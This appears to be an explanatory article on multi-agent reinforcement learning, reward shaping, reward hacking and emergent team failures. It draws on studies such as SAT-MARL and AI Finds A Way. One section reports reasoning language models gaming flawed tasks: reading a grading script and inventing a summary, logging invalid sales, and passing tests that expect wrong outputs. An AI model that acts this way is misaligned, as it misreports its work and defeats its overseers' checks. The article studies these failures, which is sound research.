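# Encoding safety requirements as shaped rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

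## Reinforcement learning with several agents, and what a specification contains

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The designer writes the reward, and training determines the behaviour. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment, such as robots that carry items between the machines of a factory. These robots must finish the order without running into each other, and they must freeze when an emergency signal sounds. One way to train them is to write every requirement into the reward as a bonus or a penalty and train the agents on the sum. In *SAT-MARL* (December 2020), Ritz, Phan and colleagues at LMU Munich and Siemens tried this approach in a simulated factory.

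### Reward, return and action values

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment at each time step and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. An episode is one run from start to finish.

A good policy earns a high total reward over the episode, not just a high reward at the next step. This total is called the return. Designers usually make later rewards count for less by applying a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯.

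The choice of discount factor γ can change the optimal behaviour even when every reward stays the same. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each move, 10 for a delivery and 0 for standing still. On a short route it moves twice and then delivers, so with γ = 0.9 the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. On a longer route with four moves before the delivery, the return is about 3.1. With γ = 0.5, the short route still returns 1.0, but the longer one returns −1.25. A robot with only the longer route available would then do better to stand still, for a return of 0.

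Many algorithms learn a policy indirectly, by estimating how good each action is. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over any randomness. On the short route, the delivery has a value of 10, the move before it has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the first move has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, which matches the earlier figure.

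Q-learning turns the equation into a procedure. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action it just took part of the way towards a target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the state it has just reached. With an old estimate of 0, a target of 8 and a learning rate of 0.5, the new estimate is 4. Over many episodes, the reward for the delivery raises the estimates for earlier and earlier steps along the route.

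A table of such estimates becomes unworkable when there are too many states to list. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes an observation and outputs one value per action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. It stores each step in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive steps are too similar to make good training data. Later versions compute the target with an older copy of the network so that the target doesn't shift at every update.

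### Several learners in one environment

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, the actions available to each agent, the probabilities that each joint action leads from one state to another, a reward function for each agent, and the local observations that the agents receive. A joint action is one action from every agent, so eight robots with six actions each have 6⁸ = 1,679,616 joint actions. A local observation is the part of the state that one agent can see. For example, a robot might see its own task list and the cells around it, but not the robot behind the next machine. Amato (2024) points out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, because so much of the state is hidden, a policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history.

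Rewards in a Markov game can be individual, where each robot gains reward for its own deliveries and loses reward for its own collisions, or shared, where every robot receives the same reward. A shared reward makes the game fully cooperative.

The simplest way to train a team is to give every agent its own DQN and let it treat the others as part of the scenery. The trouble is that the scenery learns too. Take two robots, A and B, at the two ends of a narrow corridor, and let the team earn the following amounts:

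| | B enters | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A enters** | −5 | 5 |
| **A waits** | 5 | 0 |

Early in training, B acts roughly at random and enters half the time. Entering is then worth 0 to A on average and waiting is worth 2.5, so A learns to wait. Later, B becomes cautious and enters one time in ten. Entering is now worth 4 to A and waiting is worth 0.5. The corridor and what A sees are the same as before, but A's best action is now to enter. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) adds that the effect is stronger when the agents know less about each other's policies. Amato shows that an independent learner estimates an average over whatever its teammates happened to do during training. The usual proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies because it assumes a fixed environment, though independent learners often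 perform well anyway.

### Credit assignment

A shared reward also doesn't show how much each agent contributed to it. If one of eight robots causes a collision, all eight receive −1, including a robot that was correctly processing its item at the time. The penalty tends to lower that robot's estimate of the value of processing. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a shared final reward as updating all agents "as if they contributed equally". Determining each agent's contribution to the shared result is called the credit assignment problem.

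*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways in which cooperative learning can go wrong. An agent may receive spurious rewards caused by teammates' behaviour that it cannot see. An agent may also become lazy. For example, in a two-player football team that learns from the number of goals, the weaker player's shots make the result worse on average, so that player learns not to shoot and never improves.

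Individual rewards avoid much of this when the designer can tell which agent did what. In a simulator, the designer can see which robot tried to enter an occupied cell and give that robot the collision penalty, but no single robot is obviously responsible for completing the whole order. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) observes that a designer can always add individual rewards into a team reward but cannot recover them from the total.

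### Training together, acting alone

Factory robots typically learn in a simulator, where the training algorithm has access to the full state and every robot's observations and actions. On the factory floor, each robot has only its own sensors. Centralised training with decentralised execution uses the global information to train policies that need only local observations to run. In the September 2026 revision of his text, Amato still calls these methods the most common in the field, though he warns that they do not always outperform independent learning.

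Value decomposition networks, or VDN, are the plainest example. Each agent has a network that puts out values for its own actions from its own observations. During training the algorithm adds up the values of the actions the agents took and treats the sum as the value of the joint action:

Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

It then compares this sum with a DQN-style target, built from the team reward and the sum of the agents' best next values, and backpropagates the error through the addition into every network. No agent receives its own reward. Training separates the agents' contributions over many episodes, much as a regression separates the effects of several variables. If the team does well whenever robot A takes a certain action, whatever the others do, A's term for that action rises.

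The sum is needed only during training. Afterwards, each robot picks the action with its own highest value, and because each term depends on only one robot's action, those choices together also maximise the sum. With eight robots and six actions each, the robots compare 48 values in total instead of 1,679,616.

A sum of the agents' values can represent only some team values. Suppose an order needs two parts, and the team earns 10 if both robots process theirs and 0 otherwise. No two separate terms add up to 10 when both work and to 0 in the other three cases. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that can handle this case. It replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, and requires that the team value never go down when any agent's value goes up (∂Q_team/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i). The mixing network meets this monotonicity condition because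 all its weights are zero or positive. Other networks compute those weights from the full state, so the way the agents' values combine can vary with the situation. The condition is enough to keep the useful property of VDN that each agent's own best choice is also its part of the team's best choice. The robots do not need the mixing network after training.

Neither method can reproduce the corridor table. A should enter if B waits and wait if B enters, but a monotone mixture must rank A's two actions in the same order whatever B does at that moment. Rashid and colleagues note that QMIX cannot perfectly represent any case in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same time step. Avoiding a collision is often such a case. A poor approximation may still lead to good behaviour, for instance if training settles on A always going first, but this is not guaranteed. Amato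 knows of no multi-agent learning algorithm that is certain to reach the best joint policy when agents see only part of the state.

### Requirements and constraints

A specification is the full set of requirements that a system must meet. Ritz and colleagues divide these into functional and non-functional requirements. Functional requirements concern what the system must achieve. In the factory, the robots must finish all ordered items within a certain time. Non-functional requirements concern how the system behaves while it does this. The robots should not collide or put needless wear on the machines, and they should cope with unexpected events and human intervention.

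Ritz and colleagues call a rule of conduct a hard constraint if an agent would gain by breaking it, and a soft constraint if it would not. The rule against colliding is a soft constraint. In their simulation, a robot that tries to move into a full cell stays where it is and wastes a step, so even a robot pursuing only the order has some reason to avoid collisions. The rule that robots must freeze while the emergency signal is active is a hard constraint, because it conflicts with another part of the specification. The simulation lets robots carry on during the signal, and a robot that does so finishes sooner.

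| Requirement | Kind | Does breaking it speed up the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the order | Functional | – |
| Do not collide | Non-functional, soft constraint | No, the blocked robot loses a step |
| Freeze on an emergency signal | Non-functional, hard constraint | Yes, the robot keeps working |

This usage can mislead readers who know the terms from optimisation, where a hard constraint is normally one that no acceptable solution may break. Here a constraint is "hard" if the agents have an incentive to break it. They can break either kind, and the reward penalises them when they do. Breaking a "soft" constraint can still do harm, since a real collision can wreck a robot. The label also depends on the physics of the simulation, because the rule against colliding would become a hard constraint if a robot could arrive earlier by shoving another one aside.

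### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward is 1 if the episode met the whole specification and 0 if it did not. It seems the most faithful because it has no weights to choose and rewards only what the designer wants. Ritz and colleagues reject it because agents have to satisfy all the entangled requirements at once before they see any reward, and they cannot learn from a signal that sparse.

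Suppose an untrained robot, moving at random, has a one in ten chance of finishing its item in time. If the eight robots' chances are independent, all of them finish in an average of one episode out of a hundred million, and collisions and ignored signals make success rarer still. A training run of several thousand episodes will almost certainly contain no success. Every reward is then 0, every Q-learning target soon becomes 0 + γ × 0, and the agents have no basis for choosing one action over another. An episode in which seven robots finish and two of them collide gets the same reward as one in which no robot moves.

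A rare success would not help much either, because the reward arrives only at the end. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 after fifty steps is worth about 0.8 at the start. The agents would also have to learn which of several hundred individual actions had mattered. This is the credit assignment problem again, across time as well as agents.

The usual remedy is a dense reward, which gives feedback at many steps. The designer adds a small reward for each finished processing task, a small penalty for every step, and further penalties for each collision and each move during an emergency. Random behaviour then produces differences in reward that an agent can learn from within the first few episodes. But the designer must give every requirement a numerical weight, and the agents maximise the total reward, sometimes in ways that defeat its purpose, a failure known as reward hacking.

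## How reward-maximising agents find strategies nobody intended

Reward hacking can occur even when the learning algorithm works correctly. The Q-learning update contains no term for the designer's intent. If an unforeseen strategy yields more reward than the intended one, the agent tends to settle on it. Over millions of episodes, the agent tries far more strategies than a designer could list beforehand. The same process has produced Go moves that professionals now study and a racing boat that never finishes the race.

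*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of such surprises, most from the researchers involved. It describes two routes to reward hacking. In one, the reward is flawed, and the agent follows the rules but earns a high score for behaviour that misses the goal. In the other, the reward may be sound, but the environment fails to enforce a rule the designer took for granted, such as a boundary or a law of physics. A flawed reward usually calls for a new reward, while a gap in the environment calls for a bug fix or an explicit constraint. The two routes overlap because the reward and the environment define the task together, and a designer can often close the same loophole by changing either one.

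### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

Designers introduce many flawed rewards because the intended reward is sparse, meaning that agents rarely receive it. In the dungeon game NetHack, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. Agents win too rarely for this to be the only reward, so researchers commonly train them on the game score, which also counts killed monsters, collected gold and levels descended. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards the amulet.

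The best-known case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI included in an internal benchmark for racing. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used this score as the reward, assuming it would reflect finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. The agent caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way, but its score, which the benchmark used to measure performance, was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

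DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide the agent towards the goal, and notes that shaping rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they have a particular mathematical form, called potential-based. Here the problem arose because the targets reappeared. If each target had given points only once, circling would soon have earned nothing. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent would probably not have circled forever on a track without the lagoon, so a designer cannot judge a reward function without also studying the environment.

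OpenAI proposed several remedies, including training on human demonstrations and asking people to rate the agent's behaviour. But agents can exploit human ratings too. In a later experiment, people watched a simulated robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this case by adding visual cues that helped the raters judge depth.

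A team of agents found a similar loophole in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, reward the team for every point of damage, with a bonus of 10 for each kill and 200 for winning the battle. Some enemy units have shields that absorb damage before the unit loses health and recover if nobody attacks for a while. Samvelyan recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection that the agents learned to spare these units when they could have killed them, repeatedly letting the shields recover and then attacking again.

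Agents can increase their return by repeatedly stripping an enemy's shield and letting it regrow. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lightweight version of the benchmark, rewards are divided by the sum of all enemy health, shields and bonuses, then multiplied by 20, so that the return should lie between 0 and 20. Suppose the only enemy has 100 health points and 50 shield points. Killing it earns 150 for damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the win, a total of 360, which scales to 20. Stripping the shield and backing off earns 50, or about 2.8 after scaling, and the full 20 is still available once the shield has regrown. Five such cycles before the kill bring the return to about 33.9, well above the intended maximum.

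Discounting limits the gain, because every cycle postpones the win. The benchmark's experiments use a discount factor of 0.99. If the kill takes no time, a cycle of k steps increases the discounted return when 50 + 0.99ᵏ × 360 is more than 360, which holds for cycles of up to 14 steps. Whether an agent benefits from delaying the win therefore depends on how fast shields regrow, which few designers would think to check when choosing a bonus for winning. The team patched the exploit, and the published benchmark still uses a shaped reward by default.

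### A reward that paid for collusion

When a designer computes the reward from several agents' scores, some of the agents can gain by helping each other at another's expense. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted to train an agent in environments that become harder as it improves. Their method, PAIRED, trains three learners. An adversary builds an environment, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt it. The protagonist is the agent that the designers want to train. The rewards depend on the regret:

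regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives minus the regret. If the adversary builds a maze with no way through, the antagonist and protagonist both earn 0, and so does the adversary. If the antagonist earns 8 in a maze and the protagonist earns 0, the adversary earns 8. The adversary is therefore rewarded for building mazes that are hard for the protagonist but still solvable. In a hand-designed labyrinth that the agents had never seen, protagonists trained this way succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for agents trained against an adversary that only minimised their return and 0 per cent for agents trained on random layouts.

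The researchers also tried PAIRED on a simulated robot, where the adversary applied physical forces during the episode, but Dharna and colleagues report that training failed. The adversary appeared to tell the two agents apart. It pushed the protagonist noticeably harder and made the antagonist's task easier, which widened the gap in their scores and so raised the reward of both the adversary and the antagonist. The researchers did not fully work out how the adversary told the agents apart. The two agents may have begun to visit different states, so that the current state revealed which of them was acting. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the adversary could identify.

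This could not happen in the mazes, because the adversary finished each layout before either agent entered it, and both agents got the same layout. Dharna and colleagues report no fix for the robot. However, such tasks do not always lead to collusion. In an experiment described by Dennis and colleagues, the adversary applied torques to the joints of a simulated hopping robot at every step, and the task stayed solvable.

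### Environments that leave a rule unenforced

A reward of +1 for winning a battle and −1 for losing it would have removed the incentive to farm shields, since damage would earn nothing. But a sparse reward does not protect against gaps in the environment. Jakob Foerster, another of the StarCraft benchmark's authors, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that rewards went up in the first experiments without reward shaping, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the learned policies controlled them. Outside that area, StarCraft's own AI took over the units and fought the battle competently.

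The reward in this case was accurate, because the team did win. But neither the reward nor the simulator required the agents to do the fighting themselves. Samvelyan and colleagues changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene. In the standard game, an idle unit also fights back automatically when an enemy attacks it. Their published benchmark turns this feature off for the units that the agents control.

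Hide-and-seek produced a longer series of exploits. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained hiders and seekers in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, every hider receives +1 if all hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. An episode lasts 240 steps, and during the first 96 the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward.

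In early versions, the playground had no edge, and the hiders always won by grabbing a wall and running away from the seekers forever, holding the wall behind them as a screen. The researchers then put walls around the playground and added a penalty of 10 for agents that go too far outside it. Hiders can earn up to 144 over the rest of the episode, so they could still gain overall by leaving if the penalty were deducted once, but not if it were deducted at every step outside.

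With the edge in place, the two teams began to adapt to each other. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million episodes later the hiders learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the playground. The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter.

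This "box surfing" was possible because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allows this whether or not the agent is touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grips it therefore carries the box along. The hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter, but teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time. The researchers left the flaw in the simulation, so only the other team's learning could counter it. Hiders also found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote that it had not known that its environment supported some of these strategies.

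Optimisers can also break rules that designers leave unenforced on real hardware. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. One circuit earned a near-perfect score without oscillating stably. It worked as a radio receiver, using the circuit board's tracks as an antenna and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

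### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let R₁ be the true reward, which captures everything the designer cares about, and let R₂ be the proxy, the reward that the agent receives in training. J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the returns that a policy π earns on average under each. The two rewards are hackable if the set of available policies contains two policies, π and π′, such that

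J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is truly worth 1, but the proxy pays only for the attic:

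| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The first policy scores higher than the second on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not. To score higher on this proxy, the robot must clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and it can give up at most the kitchen in exchange, so the true return does not fall.

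A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though their true value is only 2.5.

A proxy that is safe when policies make only definite choices can become hackable when they can also choose at random. In the earlier example, the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, while every room is truly worth 1. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. A policy that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The first policy therefore has the higher proxy return but the lower true return.

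The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means that the action probabilities of some policy in the set can all shift slightly, in any combination, and the resulting policy will still be in the set. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same return. The condition holds for the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, and for the sets of near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies. Considering only good policies therefore does not avoid this restriction.

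A policy's expected return is linear in its visit counts, the discounted number of times it is expected to take each action in each state. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A policy is therefore a point in the space of visit counts, and a reward function gives a direction in which the return increases. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. In an open set of policies, that change can always be made small enough to stay within the set.

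The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current step. It covers a single decision-maker and does not carry over automatically to a team whose members choose separately, because such a team cannot carry out every joint policy. An exception is any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. For such a set, some non-trivial unhackable proxy ranks the policies differently from the true reward, as the attic and bedroom proxy does. But the theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and a designer's first attempt may well resemble the attic-only one.

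A reward that sums bonuses and penalties for a list of requirements is a proxy for the full specification, so it is very likely hackable in this sense. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the definition counts any two policies that the rewards rank differently, including ones that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" for this reason. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

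Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), offer a less strict definition. They compare the agent with a reference policy, such as ordinary human behaviour, and require that the proxy correlate with the true reward when that policy acts. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition as

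J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(reference policy)

In a traffic simulation where a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow, a policy counts as reward hacking if it produces worse traffic than typical human driving. This definition excludes harmless disagreements between the proxy and true rewards. The CoastRunners boat's behaviour would still count, with human players as the reference and finishing the race as the true reward.

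### Harmful surprises and useful ones

In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, which players learn to make only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls that some Go players thought the operator had misplaced the stone. Colleagues in London who had helped to build the program were unsure for the next hour or two how the game would unfold, but AlphaGo won. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some in favour of its own, which professionals now study.

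AlphaGo improved by playing against itself and keeping whatever won more games, much the same search that sent the boat in circles. But the designers wanted exactly that, a win in Go, so the proxy and the true reward were the same. The rules of Go are also complete, and the program could not break them. A strange move that won more often was therefore a better move.

A factory's reward is an approximation, and its simulator leaves out much of the physics. An exploit learned in a simulator can fail outside it. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom, and the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing. These movements exploited errors in the imitation, so they were useless in the real game. In a factory, a strategy that relies on such an error could damage machines or injure people.

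The reward curve gives little warning of unintended strategies. Skalse and colleagues describe cases where the true return rises with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapses as the proxy keeps rising. A team that tracks only the reward sees steady progress throughout, as Foerster's team did until it watched the battles. Separate counts of collisions, finished items and ignored emergency signals would show the change. Unfamiliar behaviour alone is a poor warning sign, since a filter that rejected every move an expert found odd would have rejected AlphaGo's move 37.

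### Specification gaming in reasoning models

Language models now learn by reinforcement too. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, typically train on mathematics and programming problems with rewards for answers that pass an automatic check. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured how often such models exploit a flawed task after training. They count an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly with the evaluator. Their test suite has eight settings:

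| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing a rating link less often with hostile customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a rival Slack assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by logging an invalid sale |
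| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Coding, hard problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer after learning that it will score highly |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a harmful action because it carries a high reward |

Every leading model in the tests gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. In one data entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing. It read the grading script, saw that the script checked only the format, and made up a summary.

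To find out whether reinforcement learning causes this, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. The smallest increase came from a pair whose earlier model had already trained on other models' written reasoning. Averaged over the pairs, gaming rose by 43 per cent in the non-coding settings and 301 per cent in the coding settings, which most resemble the problems these models train on.

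The comparison supports a causal link but doesn't show how it works. Some of the earlier models made so little progress on the harder tasks that they had no chance to exploit them, so part of the rise may reflect greater ability. The researchers also couldn't tell how much of the rise came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the style of reasoning that training produces. More reasoning when answering had a weaker effect. All six models in that test gamed the tasks more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

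Two changes to the prompt reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. The first gave the model an alternative, such as permission to skip an impossible task. In the data entry setting, this cut the gaming rate to 7 per cent for Grok 4 and below 3 per cent for every other model, though it worked less well for coding. The second named the specific exploit and told the model not to use it, which brought gaming close to zero in the sales setting but again helped less with coding. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to work less well in real use, where nobody knows all the exploits in advance.

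## How agents that each meet their specification fail together

A team can fail even when each agent meets its own specification. Suppose an engineer tests two robots separately. Each starts in its own room and drives by the shortest route to a target in the other room, and both pass. When they run at the same time, they meet in the only doorway between the rooms and neither gets through. Neither robot has hacked its reward, and both now earn less than they did alone.

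*Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) traces such failures to how designers divide a team's specification into specifications for single agents. Fabian Ritz, one of the paper's co-authors, is also the first author of *SAT-MARL*.

### From a global specification to local ones

Let F* be the global specification, a yes-or-no test of the whole system's behaviour. Designers can rarely derive each agent's policy from F* directly. They can simulate what a set of joint actions leads to, but they cannot easily work backwards from a joint goal to the right individual actions, and each agent usually has only local information. So the designer writes a local specification F̂ᵢ for each agent i by choosing its reward, observations and actions. Training then produces a policy πᵢ. Together, the local specifications form the designer's approximation of F*:

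F̂ = F̂₁ ∧ F̂₂ ∧ … ∧ F̂ₙ

The symbol ∧ means "and", so F̂ holds when every agent meets its own specification. The failure occurs when F̂ holds and F* does not:

F̂₁(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F̂ₙ(πₙ) is true, but F*(π₁ ⊗ … ⊗ πₙ) is false

Here ⊗ stands for running the policies together. Altmann and colleagues call such cases emergence, the usual term for properties of a whole that its parts lack. They also give a broader formula, in which a property is emergent whenever evaluating the team gives a different result from combining the evaluations of its members. That formula includes beneficial cases, such as two robots that lift a load neither could lift alone.

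Each agent is tested alone to see whether it meets its specification. A robot that reached its target in the solo test can still fail to reach it when other robots are present, for example by getting stuck in a doorway.

Two approximations separate F* from the final behaviour. The designer makes the first when splitting F* into local specifications. A rule such as "do not block each other" is easy to lose in the split because it has no meaning for a robot that is alone. Training adds the second, because a learned policy typically meets F̂ᵢ only most of the time or under certain conditions. Better algorithms and longer training can reduce the training error, but they cannot recover a requirement that the split left out, so even a perfectly trained robot still takes the shortest route to the doorway.

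### Coin collection

Altmann and colleagues built two small gridworlds to show the effect. In both, an agent gains 50 for reaching a target and loses 1 for every step. It observes its own position and that of its nearest target, but not the other agent. Planning agents compute a short route through all the targets, while learning agents train by advantage actor-critic, in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates the return. Each agent prepares alone and meets the other only in the final test, as robots from different vendors might meet in one factory.

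In the first gridworld, two agents must collect five coins that lie along a quarter circle, in as few steps as possible. Agent 1 starts equally far from the coin at the upper left and the coin at the lower right. If it heads for the lower right, Agent 2, which is four steps closer, takes that coin first and then each of the others in turn, while Agent 1 trails behind and collects none. The example run takes 20 steps. Under the stated rewards, without discounting, Agent 2 earns 230 and Agent 1 earns −20.

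Changing the step cost fixed the problem for the planning agents. The cost of a step is now 0.55 + 0.05y, where y is the agent's vertical coordinate, instead of 1 everywhere. This gives the upward route a slightly lower cost and breaks the tie. Agent 1 now collects the two top coins, and Agent 2 collects the other three.

The learning agents got a changed distance measure for choosing their next coin:

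distance = path length + distance to the other agent, if that agent is on the path

In the example, Agent 2 is on Agent 1's path to the lower-right coin, four steps away, so the coin counts as four steps farther and Agent 1 goes up instead. This repair also gives agents information that their original observations left out, since an agent must know where the other one is to compute the measure.

The researchers then generated 20 layouts with 2 to 12 coins in random places on the quarter circle. Both types of agent showed the unwanted behaviour in 15 of the layouts. The repairs reduced the mean number of steps by at least four. The learning agents had trained only on the five-coin layout, with ten random seeds. The researchers excluded one of the ten runs because it did not converge properly.

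### Two rooms and a doorway

In the second gridworld, each agent has to reach a target in the other's room. Both start equally far from the doorway, reach it at the same time and block it until the run ends at the 30-step limit. This is a deadlock, in which each agent waits for another to move.

Once blocked, the learning agents cannot get free. In the test, each agent always takes the most probable action under its policy, given its own position and target. A blocked agent's position does not change, so its observation stays the same and it tries the same move again.

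The researchers fixed the learning agents' behaviour by adding an auxiliary target, an extra tile that one agent must visit first when the two agents' target distances are equal. The detour adds two steps to that agent's route, so the agents no longer meet in the doorway. For the planning agents, the researchers changed the step cost again, using a non-linear formula that varies along both axes. The lowest-cost route for the agent on the right now bends around the centre of its room, which gives the other agent time to come through.

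| | Learning agents | Planning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Without a repair | Blocked until step 30 | Blocked until step 30 |
| Repair | Auxiliary target | Changed step cost |
| Mean steps until both targets are reached | 13 | 16.8 |
| Training runs that converged | 6 of 10 | No training |

The mean of 13 covers only the six runs that converged. In the other four, training failed to produce a policy that met the specification, and no change to the split could have prevented that. Altmann and colleagues conclude that the task needs more sophisticated training algorithms.

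### Repairs that came after the failure

The researchers saw the agents jam, worked out that equal distances were the cause, and wrote a rule for that case. According to Altmann and colleagues' published code notes, the repairs for the learning agents are mainly in two hand-written functions, one that orders the coins and one that assigns the targets. The experiments therefore show that a designer can correct a known mismatch by changing rewards or observations, but they offer much less evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

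The random coin layouts provide some of this evidence, because the repairs worked on layouts that the designers had not tuned by hand. But the task and the type of failure stayed the same. Altmann and colleagues also note a limitation of the new distance measure. If two agents' paths to the same coin cross only just before the coin, the measure adds its penalty too late.

The doorway rule does not cover every case in which two robots block each other. If one robot reaches a one-cell doorway one step before the other, the second is standing in the only cell through which the first can leave, and they are stuck unless they can swap places. A rule for equal distances would not apply, because their distances differ by one.

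Altmann and colleagues propose that the designer repeatedly run the agents together, look for departures from F*, and adjust the rewards or observations. This process can find only failures that occur in the joint runs. Solo training never produces a blocked episode. Training the agents together would supply many joint runs, and the reward would then penalize blocking, because each agent loses 30 in a blocked episode and gains nothing. Agents with separate policies could learn from this that one of them should take a longer route.

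### Checking the split in advance

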